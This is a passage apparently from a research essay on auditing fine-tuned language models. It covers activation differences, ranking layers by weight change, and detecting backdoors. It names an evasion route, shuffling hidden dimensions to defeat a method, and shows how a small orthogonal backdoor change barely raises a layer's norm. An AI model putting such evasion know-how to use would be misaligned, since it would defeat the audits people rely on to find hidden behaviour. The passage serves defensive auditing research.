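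An agent based on GPT-5 received the results on activation differences and could also ask both models five questions. It identified at least the general aim of training for 91% of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation differences did so for only 39%.

Minder and colleagues used only the middle layer. They chose it in advance, without consulting a ranking of weight changes, because they expected it to have the richest representations. The activations there depend only on the embedding and the first half of the layers, so changes in the later half can't have affected the differences they measured. The topic must therefore have left a trace in the first half, even if the later layers changed more. But the later layers help turn that trace into text, so the results don't show that the first half holds everything the model learned.

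The method depends heavily on narrow training. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace, so the 91% success rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary instruction-tuned models.

### What a ranking could add to an audit

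None of these methods requires ranking the layers. Most use nearly all the layers, while Minder and colleagues use one fixed layer. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, which are among those that changed most in BERT and OLMo 2 13B.

The size of the changes can still help an auditor check that the comparison is valid. Zhong and Raghunathan note that an attacker could defeat their method by shuffling a model's hidden dimensions, but that this would make the overall weight difference suspiciously large. If someone had shuffled the neurons in only a few layers, ranking the layers by how much they changed would show which ones. The auditor can also skip unchanged layers when searching for new directions.

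Ranking layers by how much they changed might also help researchers decide which to examine first, since each model in the instruction-tuning audit had around a thousand directions to interpret. A researcher could easily test this on models with known backdoors by monitoring only the quarter of layers that changed most and comparing the detection rate with the rate for randomly chosen quarters.

Ranking layers by how much they changed may not reveal a backdoor inside a larger update. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning changes a layer by a norm of 1, and a backdoor adds a change of norm 0.1 at right angles to it. The total norm is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so the backdoor raises the layer's score by only half a percent. But if the ordinary change is spread over thousands of directions and the backdoor uses only one, the backdoor could still be among the strongest directions in that layer's update.
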